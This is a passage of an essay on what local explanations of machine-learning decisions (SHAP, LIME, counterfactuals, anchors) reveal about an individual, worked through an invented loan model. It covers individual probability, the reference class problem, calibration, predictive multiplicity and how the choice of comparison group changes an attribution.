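# What local explanations of a model's decision say about the individual case

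## Local explanations and four meanings of "the individual case"

A local explanation is a statement of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for one input. People ask for one when a model is too complicated to read directly and they want to know why it turned down or flagged a particular applicant or patient. The input is called the instance, and the number the model computes for it is the score. The decision usually depends on how the score compares with a cut-off. Most research on local explanations belongs to a field called explainable AI, which has produced dozens of methods since the late 2000s. Engineers now also ask why an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, did something alarming.

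The example throughout is an invented loan model. It takes two yes/no facts about an applicant, whether she has a second job and whether she has a mortgage, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank reads the score as the chance that she will repay, and approves anyone who scores 0.5 or above.

| Second job | Mortgage | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 | refuse |
| yes | no | 0.8 | approve |
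| no | yes | 0.6 | approve |
| yes | yes | 0.4 | refuse |

In this deliberately awkward example, either a second job or a mortgage alone puts an applicant above the cut-off, but having both leaves her below it. Ana has both. Her score is 0.4, so the bank refuses her.

### What Ana might hear

An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the score, relative to a comparison group. If that group is made up of applicants spread evenly over the four rows, its average score is 0.5. Ana scores 0.1 below that average, and the SHAP method attributes the whole difference to the mortgage and none of it to the second job.

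A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan at £45,000. Ana's case has two such explanations, since she would have scored 0.8 without the mortgage and 0.6 without the second job, and the bank would have approved her at either score. The second job therefore has an attribution of zero even though she would have got the loan without it. Both results are correct, because the two methods measure different things about the same row of the table.

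The third form is a rule. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define an anchor as a set of conditions under which changes to the instance's other features almost never change the prediction. In their lending data, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. Ana's anchor has to include both the second job and the mortgage, because the bank approves applicants who have only one of them. The anchor covers exactly the applicants who share her row.

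All three are local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs, and it can look quite different. Across the evenly spread applicants, a mortgage has no effect on the score on average, because it adds 0.4 for people without a second job and subtracts 0.4 for people with one. A second job raises the score by 0.2 on average, but because Ana has a mortgage, it lowers hers from 0.6 to 0.4. A bank officer who knew only the averages would tell Ana that her second job had helped and that her mortgage had made no difference.

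Conversely, a local explanation holds for the decision at hand. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that it gives no evidence that the model as a whole deserves trust.

### A short history of the methods

Until the late 2000s, most techniques for finding influential features gave one answer for a whole dataset. The exceptions included decision trees, which show the path each case takes; research on expert systems, which had measured the influence of single pieces of evidence since the 1980s; and two 2008 papers that left features out for one instance at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) then proposed a general method for any classifier, which takes the slope of the predicted probability with respect to each feature at the instance.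 A large positive slope means that a small increase in that feature would raise the predicted probability.

The main test by Baehrens and colleagues used a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations, built from laboratory results on 6,512 compounds. For nearly all the non-steroids that contained an epoxide (a small reactive ring of atoms), more epoxide meant a higher predicted risk, but for nearly all the steroids that contained one, it meant a very slightly lower risk. An average over all compounds would have hidden this exception. Baehrens and colleagues knew that the model agreed with the chemistry only because chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids resist the epoxide's effect.

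*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates many altered copies of the instance, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the closest copies. In one demonstration, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the posts held back from training, but a single LIME explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

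A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all approximate the model's score as a baseline plus one number per feature. They then borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and proved that only one assignment of numbers in this form meets three conditions they considered desirable.

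Demand for such tools had grown by then. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace this demand to two events in 2016: a research programme at the US defence agency DARPA and the EU's adoption of its data protection regulation, the GDPR. They read the GDPR as containing a "right to explanation", but Wachter and colleagues deny that it contains a binding one. Researchers have kept up with the demand for methods. Of the 105 works in Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 56 introduce a method.

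### Four things Ana may be asking about

Suppose Ana asks the bank, "Why me?" She could be asking about at least four different things, and the word "individual" applies to each.

A question about the individual case could concern the score, such as why this model returns 0.4 for a record with two yeses in it. The bank can investigate that by changing the entries and running the model again, without knowing anything more about Ana. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, says such an inquiry is easy when the model stays fixed, its predictions involve no random sampling, and the investigator can easily query it. The explanation doesn't depend on whether the model is right. Baehrens and colleagues stress that their explanations concern the label the algorithm assigned, however large its error. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts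 somebody for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust even though it doesn't make anyone more trustworthy.

Ana may instead be asking about her own outcome: whether she would have failed to repay, and what in her circumstances would have caused that. Watson makes the same distinction with an imaginary patient, Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. Jack might want to know what in the algorithm led to the diagnosis, or what in his body accounts for the disease.

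A true statement about a model's score can be badly misleading about the patient. In a well-known case that Watson retells, a network trained on hospital records predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra attention had kept them alive. "Asthma lowered this patient's score" was true of the network, but a doctor who took it to mean that asthma made the patient safer could have sent home someone in danger.

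This gap can also arise without unusual hospital routines. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, against the doctor's request. In an attribution, the carbohydrates count against diabetes. That is reasonable as evidence, since breakfast is another possible reason for a high glucose level, but it does not mean that eating more carbohydrates protects against the disease. Ana's case is further complicated because the bank refused her the loan, so nobody will ever observe whether she would have repaid it.

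Another meaning is the effect of a change, such as Ana giving up her second job. Removing the job from her record raises her score to 0.6. In reality, though, she would have to resign and lose the wages, so the bank would approve her just when repaying had become harder. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such knock-on effects because, they argue, accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to a lay audience.

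Applicants are likely to assume that the advice accounts for the knock-on effects of following it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whom a bank advises to reapply with $14,000. She works out that with a somewhat higher income she could save $5,000 a year, and plans to reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when her age and income have changed, and that saving more than the target cannot hurt, but the bank's statement guarantees neither.

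*CAS* (2026), which proposes a score for the effects of interventions, treats an intervention's effect on a person as a separate target from the explanation of a prediction. LIME and SHAP explain why a fitted model makes a prediction, but an intervention can have a real effect on a person and still receive little predictive importance. Shared vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, checks local explanations against individual-level causal effects and likens these to the effect of a treatment on one person. But its "treatment" is a change to a concept in a text, and its "outcome" is the model's prediction.

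Finally, Ana may be asking about the event, meaning this refusal on this day, however it came about. If she left the second job in spring and a clerk never updated the file, a complete account of the refusal would include the clerk's mistake, but an attribution over the two features would not. Even with a correct file, one may ask which of several facts caused the refusal on this occasion. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes two rejected applicants, Alice and Bob. In its causal model, gender played a larger part in Alice's rejection than in Bob's. SHAP nevertheless gives gender equal weight in both, because the values "female" and "male" lie equally far from the average prediction, in opposite directions. The paper's own measure distinguishes the two cases because it includes an intermediate step, a check with a "failed" result.

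For Ana's loan model, there is little difference between the event and the score, because the same record always gets the same score. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt can end differently, and "why did it do that?" may refer to only one of them.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also distinguishes four targets, but they are different ones: the fitted model, its training data, the population behind the data, and the true causal mechanism that generates outcomes. This scheme is useful for asking how far an explanation reaches beyond the model. However, it moves from the model to general facts about the world, and it has no separate place for Ana's own repayment, the consequences of her resignation or the refusal she received.

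People, including experts, move easily between these meanings. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to score the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage. They generated counterfactual statements from it, for example that one woman would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. They described these statements as similar to risk factors that doctors already use, such as the warning that a body mass index over 40 puts a person at greater risk of ill-health. Unlike the doctor's warning, which is about a person's body, the generated statement is about what the network returns for a different row of numbers. A patient who accepts the comparison treats a statement about her score as one about her outcome. If she then sets about changing her insulin level, she also assumes that the change will affect her outcome, though she has no new evidence for either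 step. Elsewhere, Wachter and colleagues write that counterfactuals describe only a system's "beliefs", and suggest that an accurate causal model might better serve doctors choosing a treatment. Attributions can be misread in the same way, and Günther and colleagues list this among the common misinterpretations of SHAP.

Ana's score, her outcome, the effect of a change and the refusal she received are four different things, but she could easily confuse them. Within seconds she could go from "my mortgage counted 0.1 against me in the score" to "my mortgage makes me a bad risk" to "I should pay it off", because each step sounds like a restatement of the one before. Which of the four can she learn about from a local explanation, and what would have to be true of the model and the world for her to do so?

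## Whether a single case has a probability of its own

The bank reads Ana's score of 0.4 as a 40% chance that she will repay. If she really has such a chance, a local explanation might help to show where it comes from. But Ana would take out this loan only once and would either repay it or not, so nobody could count how often she repays it. It is therefore unclear what would make 40% the right figure for her, rather than 30% or 70%.

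People are unsure what such figures mean even in everyday life. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) describes a survey in which pedestrians in five cities were asked to explain a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Several thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 out of 100 clouds would be black. Meteorologists mean that when the weather is like today's, it rains the next day in three cases out of ten.

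### Readings of "40%"

On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion in a group. "Ana has a 40% chance of repaying" then means something like "40% of past borrowers with a second job and a mortgage repaid". In the idealised version, the group is an endless series of trials under identical conditions, such as tosses of one coin, and the probability is the limit that the proportion approaches. Statisticians still like this reading, but most philosophers consider it dead, as Hubert (2020) acknowledges in *Reviving Frequentism*. Hubert defends a version that derives probabilities from physics, as the long-run frequencies that almost all starting conditions of a system would produce, but accepts that some ordinary talk of probability will need a different account. One difficulty for the frequency reading is that the 40% describes the borrowers as a group, and treating it as Ana's own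 probability takes a further step.

The propensity reading, which the philosopher Karl Popper championed in the 1950s, treats probability as a disposition of a particular set-up. A lump of arsenic has a propensity to kill whoever swallows it, even if nobody ever does, and in the same way Ana's circumstances might dispose her to repay with a strength of 0.4. This reading is about Ana herself, but Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure a propensity except by going back to frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, uses the weather to explain why the mathematics of probability also fits dispositions badly. If there is a probability of rain on Tuesday given Monday's weather, there is also a probability of Monday's weather given rain on Tuesday. The first could be a propensity, but the second could not, because Tuesday's rain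 cannot affect Monday's weather.

On the personal reading, a probability is a person's degree of belief, or credence, which shows in the odds at which they would bet. A loan officer with a credence of 0.4 that Ana will repay would pay up to 40p for a ticket worth £1 if she does. A colleague who knows her better might pay up to 70p, and both would be reporting their credences accurately. The probability is about Ana, but it depends just as much on who is forecasting and what they know.

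Dawid divides theories of probability into "groupist" ones, which treat it as an attribute of groups, and "individualist" ones, which attach it to single events. The frequency reading is groupist. Propensities and credences are individualist, as are the older classical theory, which counts equally likely outcomes, and the logical theory, which measures how far the available information supports a conclusion. People often switch between the two kinds of probability without noticing. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and added that the risk is different for each woman. The number apparently came from a group figure on a testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with mutations in either of two genes.

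### Two routes between groups and individuals

Dawid examines whether that step is ever legitimate, first by trying to reason from the group to the individual. This looks easy with a coin. If 30% of a very long series of tosses came up heads, and the next toss is a repeat under identical conditions, 30% is a sensible probability of heads. But borrowers are never identical in all relevant respects.

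On the personal reading, a forecaster only needs to regard the cases as exchangeable, which means that their order makes no difference to the forecaster's probabilities. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a forecaster must be certain that the proportion of cases with the outcome will settle at some limit, and, on learning that limit, must adopt it as the probability for each case. So a group frequency can serve as an individual's probability, but only for a forecaster who cannot tell the members of the group apart. In Dawid's example, someone who knows nothing about the students in a class may use the overall failure rate as the risk that one of them, Karl, will fail, but not after learning that Karl is particularly bright.

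Karl's case also shows that several frequencies can qualify at once. His risk of failing Statistics could be his failure rate across his other exams, the failure rate of other students in Statistics, or, if he may resit as often as he likes, his own failure rate over many attempts at Statistics. These rates usually differ. The rate over his own attempts sounds the most personal, but it is an odd measure of his risk on the first attempt if each failure lowers his confidence and makes the next one more likely, because his long-run rate then depends on how his early attempts happened to turn out.

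For real people, the usual practice is to match on a few characteristics. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, an insurer might take his age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and look up the death rate among people who share them. Dawid calls the result an "individualized" risk, to distinguish it from an individual risk. It is useful, but it depends on which characteristics the insurer chose and leaves out everything else the insurer knows about Sam. Dawid sees little evidence that the figure would stabilize as the insurer added more detail, and such evidence would be hard to collect because the number of matching people shrinks until only Sam is left.

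The second route starts with forecasts for individuals, whatever their source, and tests them against what happens. The basic test is calibration, which requires the average forecast to equal the proportion of events that occur. This is a weak requirement. If it rains exactly every other day, a forecaster who always announces 50% passes. Looking only at days with a forecast of 50% doesn't change the result, because that includes every day. But the forecaster fails a check of every second day, because it rains on all of those days or on none. The strictest version checks every subset of cases that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as the Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

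Dawid proved that, under this strict version, if two forecasters use the same information and both pass all the tests, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the cases accumulate. The proof does not assume that true probabilities exist, so frequencies alone seem to fix the figures for individual cases.

The tests fix the forecasts only in the long run, so one could change the forecasts for Ana and any finite number of other people and still pass every test. No general procedure is sure to produce forecasts that pass. Those that do pass are right only relative to what Dawid calls an information base, the facts that the forecaster takes into account.

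In the loan example, Ana's chance of repaying depends on which information the bank uses. Suppose that 40% of past borrowers in her row of the table repaid, and that the bank now looks up how long each of them had lived at the same address. A quarter had been there for more than five years, and 70% of these repaid, compared with 30% of the rest. The average is still 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4. Forecasts of 0.4 for everybody in the row pass every test that uses only jobs and mortgages, while forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 also pass the tests that use addresses. If Ana has lived in her house for ten years, her chance of repaying is 40% given only her job and mortgage, and 70% given her time at the address as well. Neither figure is mistaken, but the bank would approve her only on the second. More detail might split the chances again, perhaps all the way to 0 and 1.

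Dawid thinks forecasters should ideally use the most detailed information they have, but that it can be sensible to settle for a few characteristics because detailed forecasts are the hardest to get right. He says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!", so other people can judge a forecaster by calibration over many cases but not by closeness to those risks.

### The reference class problem

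The obstacle on the way from the group to the individual has a name, the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave it its standard form in 1949. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. To give a single case a probability, one has to put it in a class and use the frequency in that class.
2. Every case belongs to many classes.
3. The frequencies in these classes differ.
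4. Nothing singles out one of the classes as the right one.

If all this is true, Ana has no probability of her own, only a different one for each class she belongs to. It is hard to deny that people belong to many classes with different frequencies, so most of those who try to solve the problem look for a rule for choosing which class to use.

Reichenbach's rule was to take the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but classes cannot always be ordered from wide to narrow. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair. Both classes are narrower than the class of men, but neither is narrower than the other.

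A case that Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, take from the philosophy of law shows how far apart such classes can be. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if one treats him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian, and there are no statistics on other Canadian Scouts. (With these particular numbers, Alfred must in fact have paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers unless one person counts twice, and he is the only person who can. None of the three percentages gives any hint of this.)

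The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a different rule, which limits how far to narrow the class. One should divide people by every characteristic known to change the probability, and by no others, and then use the broadest class that results. Salmon called such a class homogeneous. The bank should therefore divide Ana's row by time at the same address, which splits 40% into 70% and 30%, but presumably not by house number. The rule can only use characteristics that somebody has thought to record, though, and Salmon accepted that a class that seems homogeneous may still contain relevant differences nobody knows about.

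Courts have had to choose a reference class in real cases. On 10 December 1991, officers at New York's JFK airport arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427.7 grams of heroin. Trial evidence showed he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount carried on all eight. The trial court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, which gives about 3.4 kilograms. An appeals court rejected this estimate for lack of "specific evidence". Analysts then estimated the earlier loads from records of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK between Shonubi's first and last trips.

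Instead of those 117, the court could have used all smugglers caught at JFK, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or smugglers in general, and Buchholz points out that each choice would have given a very different total. Shonubi also belonged to the class of airline passengers and the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge. Multiplying by eight relies on the narrowest class, which contains only Shonubi, and uses his single measured trip to represent all the others. The 117 smugglers provide better statistics, but those statistics describe other people. Under Salmon's rule, the court would check whether nationality or airport makes a difference to the amount carried, and drop whichever does not. That check is sensible, but it requires still more data on other smugglers.

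In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. If probabilities are propensities, one has to decide which of Ana's circumstances belong to the set-up that disposes her to repay. On the classical interpretation, one has to decide which outcomes to count. Two coin tosses have three outcomes if one counts heads (none, one or two) and four if the order matters, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either list. A logical probability depends on which information one includes. For personal probability, Hájek poses a dilemma. If any consistent set of beliefs is allowed, a person may be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they are 1% sure that it won't, and such probabilities are useless as a guide. If evidence has to constrain the beliefs, the person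 must decide which frequencies should count, which is the reference class problem again.

This debate also arises in medicine. In *Epidemiological Evidence*, Fuller worries about doctors who treat a population's risk as a propensity of the individual patient. If 3% of a population has a heart attack within ten years, each member might have a 3% risk, or 3% might be certain to have one while the rest have no risk. Fuller also notes that the risk of a heart attack or stroke varies between common groups of patients, from under 1% to over 50%. Fuller proposes reading the patient's risk as the doctor's credence. A doctor who knows only the 3% figure can reasonably adopt it, and a doctor who knows more can use clinical judgement.

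Devanesan replies that calling the figure a credence doesn't help the doctor choose it. A doctor usually knows more, for instance that the patient has diabetes, smokes or is an athlete, and each fact puts the patient in another class with another frequency. Or the patient may take two drugs that doctors have studied only separately. Their effects might add up, cancel out or do harm in combination, and if nobody knows which, the doctor could not rationally adopt any figure. Devanesan would instead build a causal model of how the outcome comes about, estimate the patient's propensity from that, and set the credence to match.

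I think the reply succeeds as an objection to Fuller's solution, but the proposal still improves the wording. "Given what I know, I'd put your risk at 3%" makes clear that the number is based on the speaker's knowledge, which "your risk is 3%" leaves out.

### Whether machine learning escapes the problem

A modern model can take in thousands of features, and nobody has to choose a class by hand. Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can therefore overcome some instances of the problem, at least where the aim is prediction. Each feature narrows the class, so a dataset with thousands of features defines very narrow classes, and a dataset with very many records can still provide reliable statistics. Traditional methods cannot make full use of such data because a model with many variables tends to overfit, which means that it memorises accidents of the training data and then predicts new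 cases badly. For the Shonubi case, the legal scholar Edward Cheng and the mathematician James Franklin each proposed choosing the variables with statistical techniques that penalise complicated models or discard irrelevant variables. Buchholz objects that when thousands of variables are relevant, such techniques would have to discard many of them.

Deep networks often behave differently. As a network grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the textbooks predict. But once the network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, the error can fall again, often below its earlier minimum. Part of the explanation seems to be that the usual training algorithm tends to find simple solutions and gives irrelevant features little or no weight. Buchholz concludes that such a network uses all and only the relevant features, so its classes are both narrow, as Reichenbach wanted,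 and homogeneous in Salmon's sense.

Buchholz limits the claim to certain data-rich tasks, such as classifying images, and warns that training can stop short of the best solution and that tiny changes to an input can fool some networks. A footnote adds a more basic limit, that the class is the narrowest possible only relative to the available data. The bank's form has only two entries, so a network of any depth must return the same number for Ana as for everyone else who answers yes to both. The design of the form had already put her in that class. Roth and Tolbert write that training a model amounts to finding groupings automatically and "does not avoid the problem".

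A longer form would put Ana in a smaller class, but the model's number for her would then depend less on people who match her. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, imagine a favourable credit profile, with a very high income, that fits only three people among millions, two of whom defaulted. Few people would want a model to give the next such applicant a two-thirds risk of default. A good model would rely on the general trend that people with higher incomes default less. Its prediction would then depend mostly on people outside the class, and on which people the developers had included.

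Höltgen and Williamson measured how much this matters, using US census data to predict incomes in the four largest states. They trained one model on records from 2017 and another on records from 2014 to 2017. The two were about equally accurate on people from 2018, but for around 10% of those people the predictions differed by at least 10%. The choice of how many years of records to use can therefore noticeably change a person's predicted chance.

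Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, accepts all this and concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the situation and a rule that turns the description into a number. Even the probabilities of dice look objective only because extra information about a throw rarely helps to predict it. For roulette, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s that predicted outcomes better than the standard odds. If probabilities are not properties of events, there is no true probability for a reference class to reveal, and one picks a method expected to be calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about.

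Calibration on the right sets is enough to make good decisions overall. Suppose the bank gains £1,000 from each loan that a borrower repays and loses £1,000 on each default, and that its scores are calibrated. Of 1,000 applicants who score 0.6, 600 will repay, so lending to them earns £200,000. Lending to 1,000 applicants who score 0.4 would lose the same amount. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore the right policy, and the bank doesn't need to know which applicants would repay, or whether any of them has a probability of her own.

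This is a convincing account of why the bank should want scores, but it is less useful to Ana, who has only one application. Höltgen says that Jolie was right to take 87% as her own risk, provided she understood that the figure was constructed and depended on a model. But another method, calibrated on other sets, could have given her a different figure that was hers in the same sense. Höltgen also grants that we can't expect calibration on a set as small as a few grave decisions, such as choices of cancer treatment. A good record gives some reason to trust the next prediction, but beyond that one should judge the policy rather than the single decision. The choice of class now depends on whose purposes the method should serve. The bank cares about all its loans, while Ana might prefer a method calibrated on people who have lived in the same house for ten years.

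### When two good models disagree about one person

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person very different scores, a related problem that machine learning researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows that such disagreements can be resolved, although its method does not reveal anyone's true probability.

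They use two imaginary worlds to illustrate why it cannot. In one, the probability of rain is one half every day. In the other, God chose half of all days at random before the start of time, made rain certain on those days and ruled it out on the rest. Records of past rain would look the same in both worlds, so the inhabitants could not work out which one they live in from any amount of such data. They could still compare forecasters, and if somebody predicted new days more accurately than the constant forecast of one half, they would have to admit that the constant forecast could be improved.

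Their procedure for reconciling two models uses the same idea. It takes the people on whom the models differ by more than some tolerance and splits them into two groups by which model scores them higher. In the larger group, the models' average predictions clearly differ, so they cannot both match the proportion of people who repaid, and at least one model must be wrong. The procedure shifts that model's predictions for the group so that their average is correct, which also lowers its error over the whole population, and then compares the models again. Because error cannot fall below zero, the process must end, and it does so only when the models' predictions are close for almost everyone.

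Suppose the bank trained its model on four years of records, and a rival model was trained on the last year alone. The two models give the same scores except in Ana's row, where the rival model gives 0.6 instead of 0.4. The bank checks 500 recent borrowers with a second job and a mortgage and finds that 290 of them, or 58%, repaid. The rival model's score was off by 0.02 and the bank's by 0.18. The bank raises its score for the row to 0.58, and Ana gets her loan.

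The procedure requires little computation and a modest amount of data. Roth and Tolbert estimate that bringing the predictions of two fairly accurate models within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people takes on the order of 800 rounds, which a computer can run in seconds, and 34,000 records. The number of records does not grow with the number of features. However, the improved models may be more complicated than the originals. Multiplicity arises because developers restrict themselves to one type of model, such as small decision trees, and the procedure works by using models outside that type.

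Under the heading "What about Kasey?", Roth and colleagues consider an obvious complaint. Two reconciled models might agree to within one percentage point on 99% of people, but Kasey, who is in the remaining 1%, could ask why that should satisfy him. They answer that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but can promise that there are few people like him. Because the group is small, an institution can treat its members with more care, by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is more favourable to them. More data would shrink the group further but never eliminate it.

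This is good advice for institutions, and it would have helped Ana. But Roth and Tolbert concede that the problem becomes manageable only for predictions at scale and remains unsolved for a single person. Even for the other 99%, the models' agreement does not make their figure true. In the world where God fixed the weather in advance, two forecasters who both say "one half" agree with each other and are wrong about the probability of rain every day.

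Perhaps Ana could be given a range instead of a single number. Software for assessing the risk of violence already reports such ranges, and in one of Dawid's examples the likelihood that a person will commit a violent act is "between 20 and 32 percent". In 2007 the psychologist Stephen Hart and colleagues tried to calculate the margin of error for an individual, using an analogy to cards. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the share of wins should lie between 74% and 76%, but for a single deal they calculated a range of 12% to 99%. Dawid objects that the share of wins on a single deal can only be 0 or 100%, which no interval in between usefully describes.

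A theorem also limits more careful attempts. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that use past cases to compute a range for a new outcome, such as the amount a bank will recover from a borrower, without assuming anything about the shape of the data. Such a method can guarantee that, on average across all borrowers, 90% of its ranges will contain the true amount, but it cannot usefully guarantee this for borrowers with one exact record if the records are so detailed that none recurs. The past data then contain nobody with that record, so the method cannot rule out that such people behave quite differently from everybody else, and a range that allowed for this would have to be infinitely wide.

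Foygel Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, that the ranges are right 90% of the time within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They proved that essentially no method does better than the crude one of widening the ranges until they cover 99% of the whole population. This works because even if the remaining 1% all fell in one such group, they would make up at most a tenth of it.

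The bank can still estimate the repayment rate in Ana's row, because thousands of people give the same two answers. The theorem applies once the bank adds her income to the penny and the length of time she has held each job. As the description becomes more specific to her, the data can guarantee less about her. The bank can still get narrow ranges by assuming that similar borrowers behave similarly, but its guarantee to Ana then depends on that assumption.

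### What an explanation of the score inherits

An attribution divides up the difference between Ana's score and an average, so uncertainty about the score carries over to the parts. When her row scored 0.4, SHAP attributed −0.1 to the mortgage and nothing to the second job. The reconciled model raises that score to 0.58 and leaves the other three rows unchanged. The average over the evenly spread comparison group then rises to 0.545, and the same calculation attributes about −0.03 to the mortgage and +0.07 to the second job. The second job, which had an attribution of zero, is now the main point in her favour, although Ana has not changed and the bank has only learned how 500 other people repaid their loans.

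Both attributions correctly describe their models. They break down Ana's own risk only if she has a risk of her own and the model estimates it correctly. The bank can avoid assuming this by naming the class: "Of earlier borrowers with a second job and a mortgage, 40% repaid, and our model gave you the score it gives all of them." Ana could then ask why the bank left out her ten years in the same house.

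## How the choice of comparison group shapes an attribution

An attribution depends on a comparison group, just as the bank's figure of 40% depends on a class of earlier borrowers. So far, that group has been applicants spread evenly over the four rows of the table. Compared with them, Ana's mortgage gets an attribution of −0.1 and her second job gets 0. With other groups, her second job can count for or against her, even though her record, the model and her score of 0.4 stay the same.

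### Where the group enters

One can picture SHAP as filling in Ana's form. At the start the form is blank, and the only available score is the average for the comparison group. Her entries then go in one at a time until the score reaches 0.4. Each entry gets the change in the score at the moment it goes in, averaged over every possible order. In symbols, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

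Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the entries for the features in S are on the form. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A model cannot score a half-empty form, so somebody has to decide what goes in the blanks. Lundberg and Lee took that decision as already made in their proof that SHAP's numbers are unique. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe the two usual choices:

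- The interventional value function copies the missing entries from members of the comparison group, whoever they are: v(S) is the average of f(x on S, r elsewhere) over all members r.
- The observational value function uses only the members who share Ana's entries in S: v(S) is the average of f(r) over those members.

Interventional and observational Shapley values can differ on whether a model uses a feature at all. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a moving company whose model uses only sex, giving every man a 1 and every woman a 0. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who lift badly, and 10% are women who lift badly. For a man who lifts well, the interventional version attributes 0.10 to his sex and nothing to his lifting ability. The observational version attributes 0.05 to each, even though the model ignores lifting ability, because everyone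 in this group who lifts well is a man.

The interventional version also has a drawback, because it can feed the model impossible records, such as the teenage grandmothers mentioned in Watson's *Rational Shapley Values* (2021). Sarpong and Commey report an unsettled dispute in which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational one for managing risk. Lundberg and Lee started from the observational definition, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes, but their popular program KernelSHAP uses the interventional one by default. Ana's question about her score concerns what the model does with her entries, so the interventional version suits her better.

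LIME's comparison group consists of its altered copies of the instance, z. The simple model g that it fits to them, usually a weighted sum of a few features, is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Ω(g) penalizes complexity, D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the instance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. The attributions are the slopes of g.

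Suppose that LIME generates all four rows of the loan table equally often, that D² counts the altered entries, and that there is no penalty. Ana's second job then gets a slope of −0.19 with a kernel width of 0.5 and +0.15 with a width of 2. The sign changes at a width of about 0.95. As the kernel narrows, the slope approaches −0.2, the effect of the job on an applicant who has a mortgage, and as the kernel widens, it approaches +0.2, the average effect over all four rows. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to be local, but its explanation can reflect the global pattern instead, depending on the kernel width, which Ana would never see.

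The third method, integrated gradients, needs a model whose slopes one can calculate, such as a neural network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced it. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the instance x and adds up each feature's slope on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

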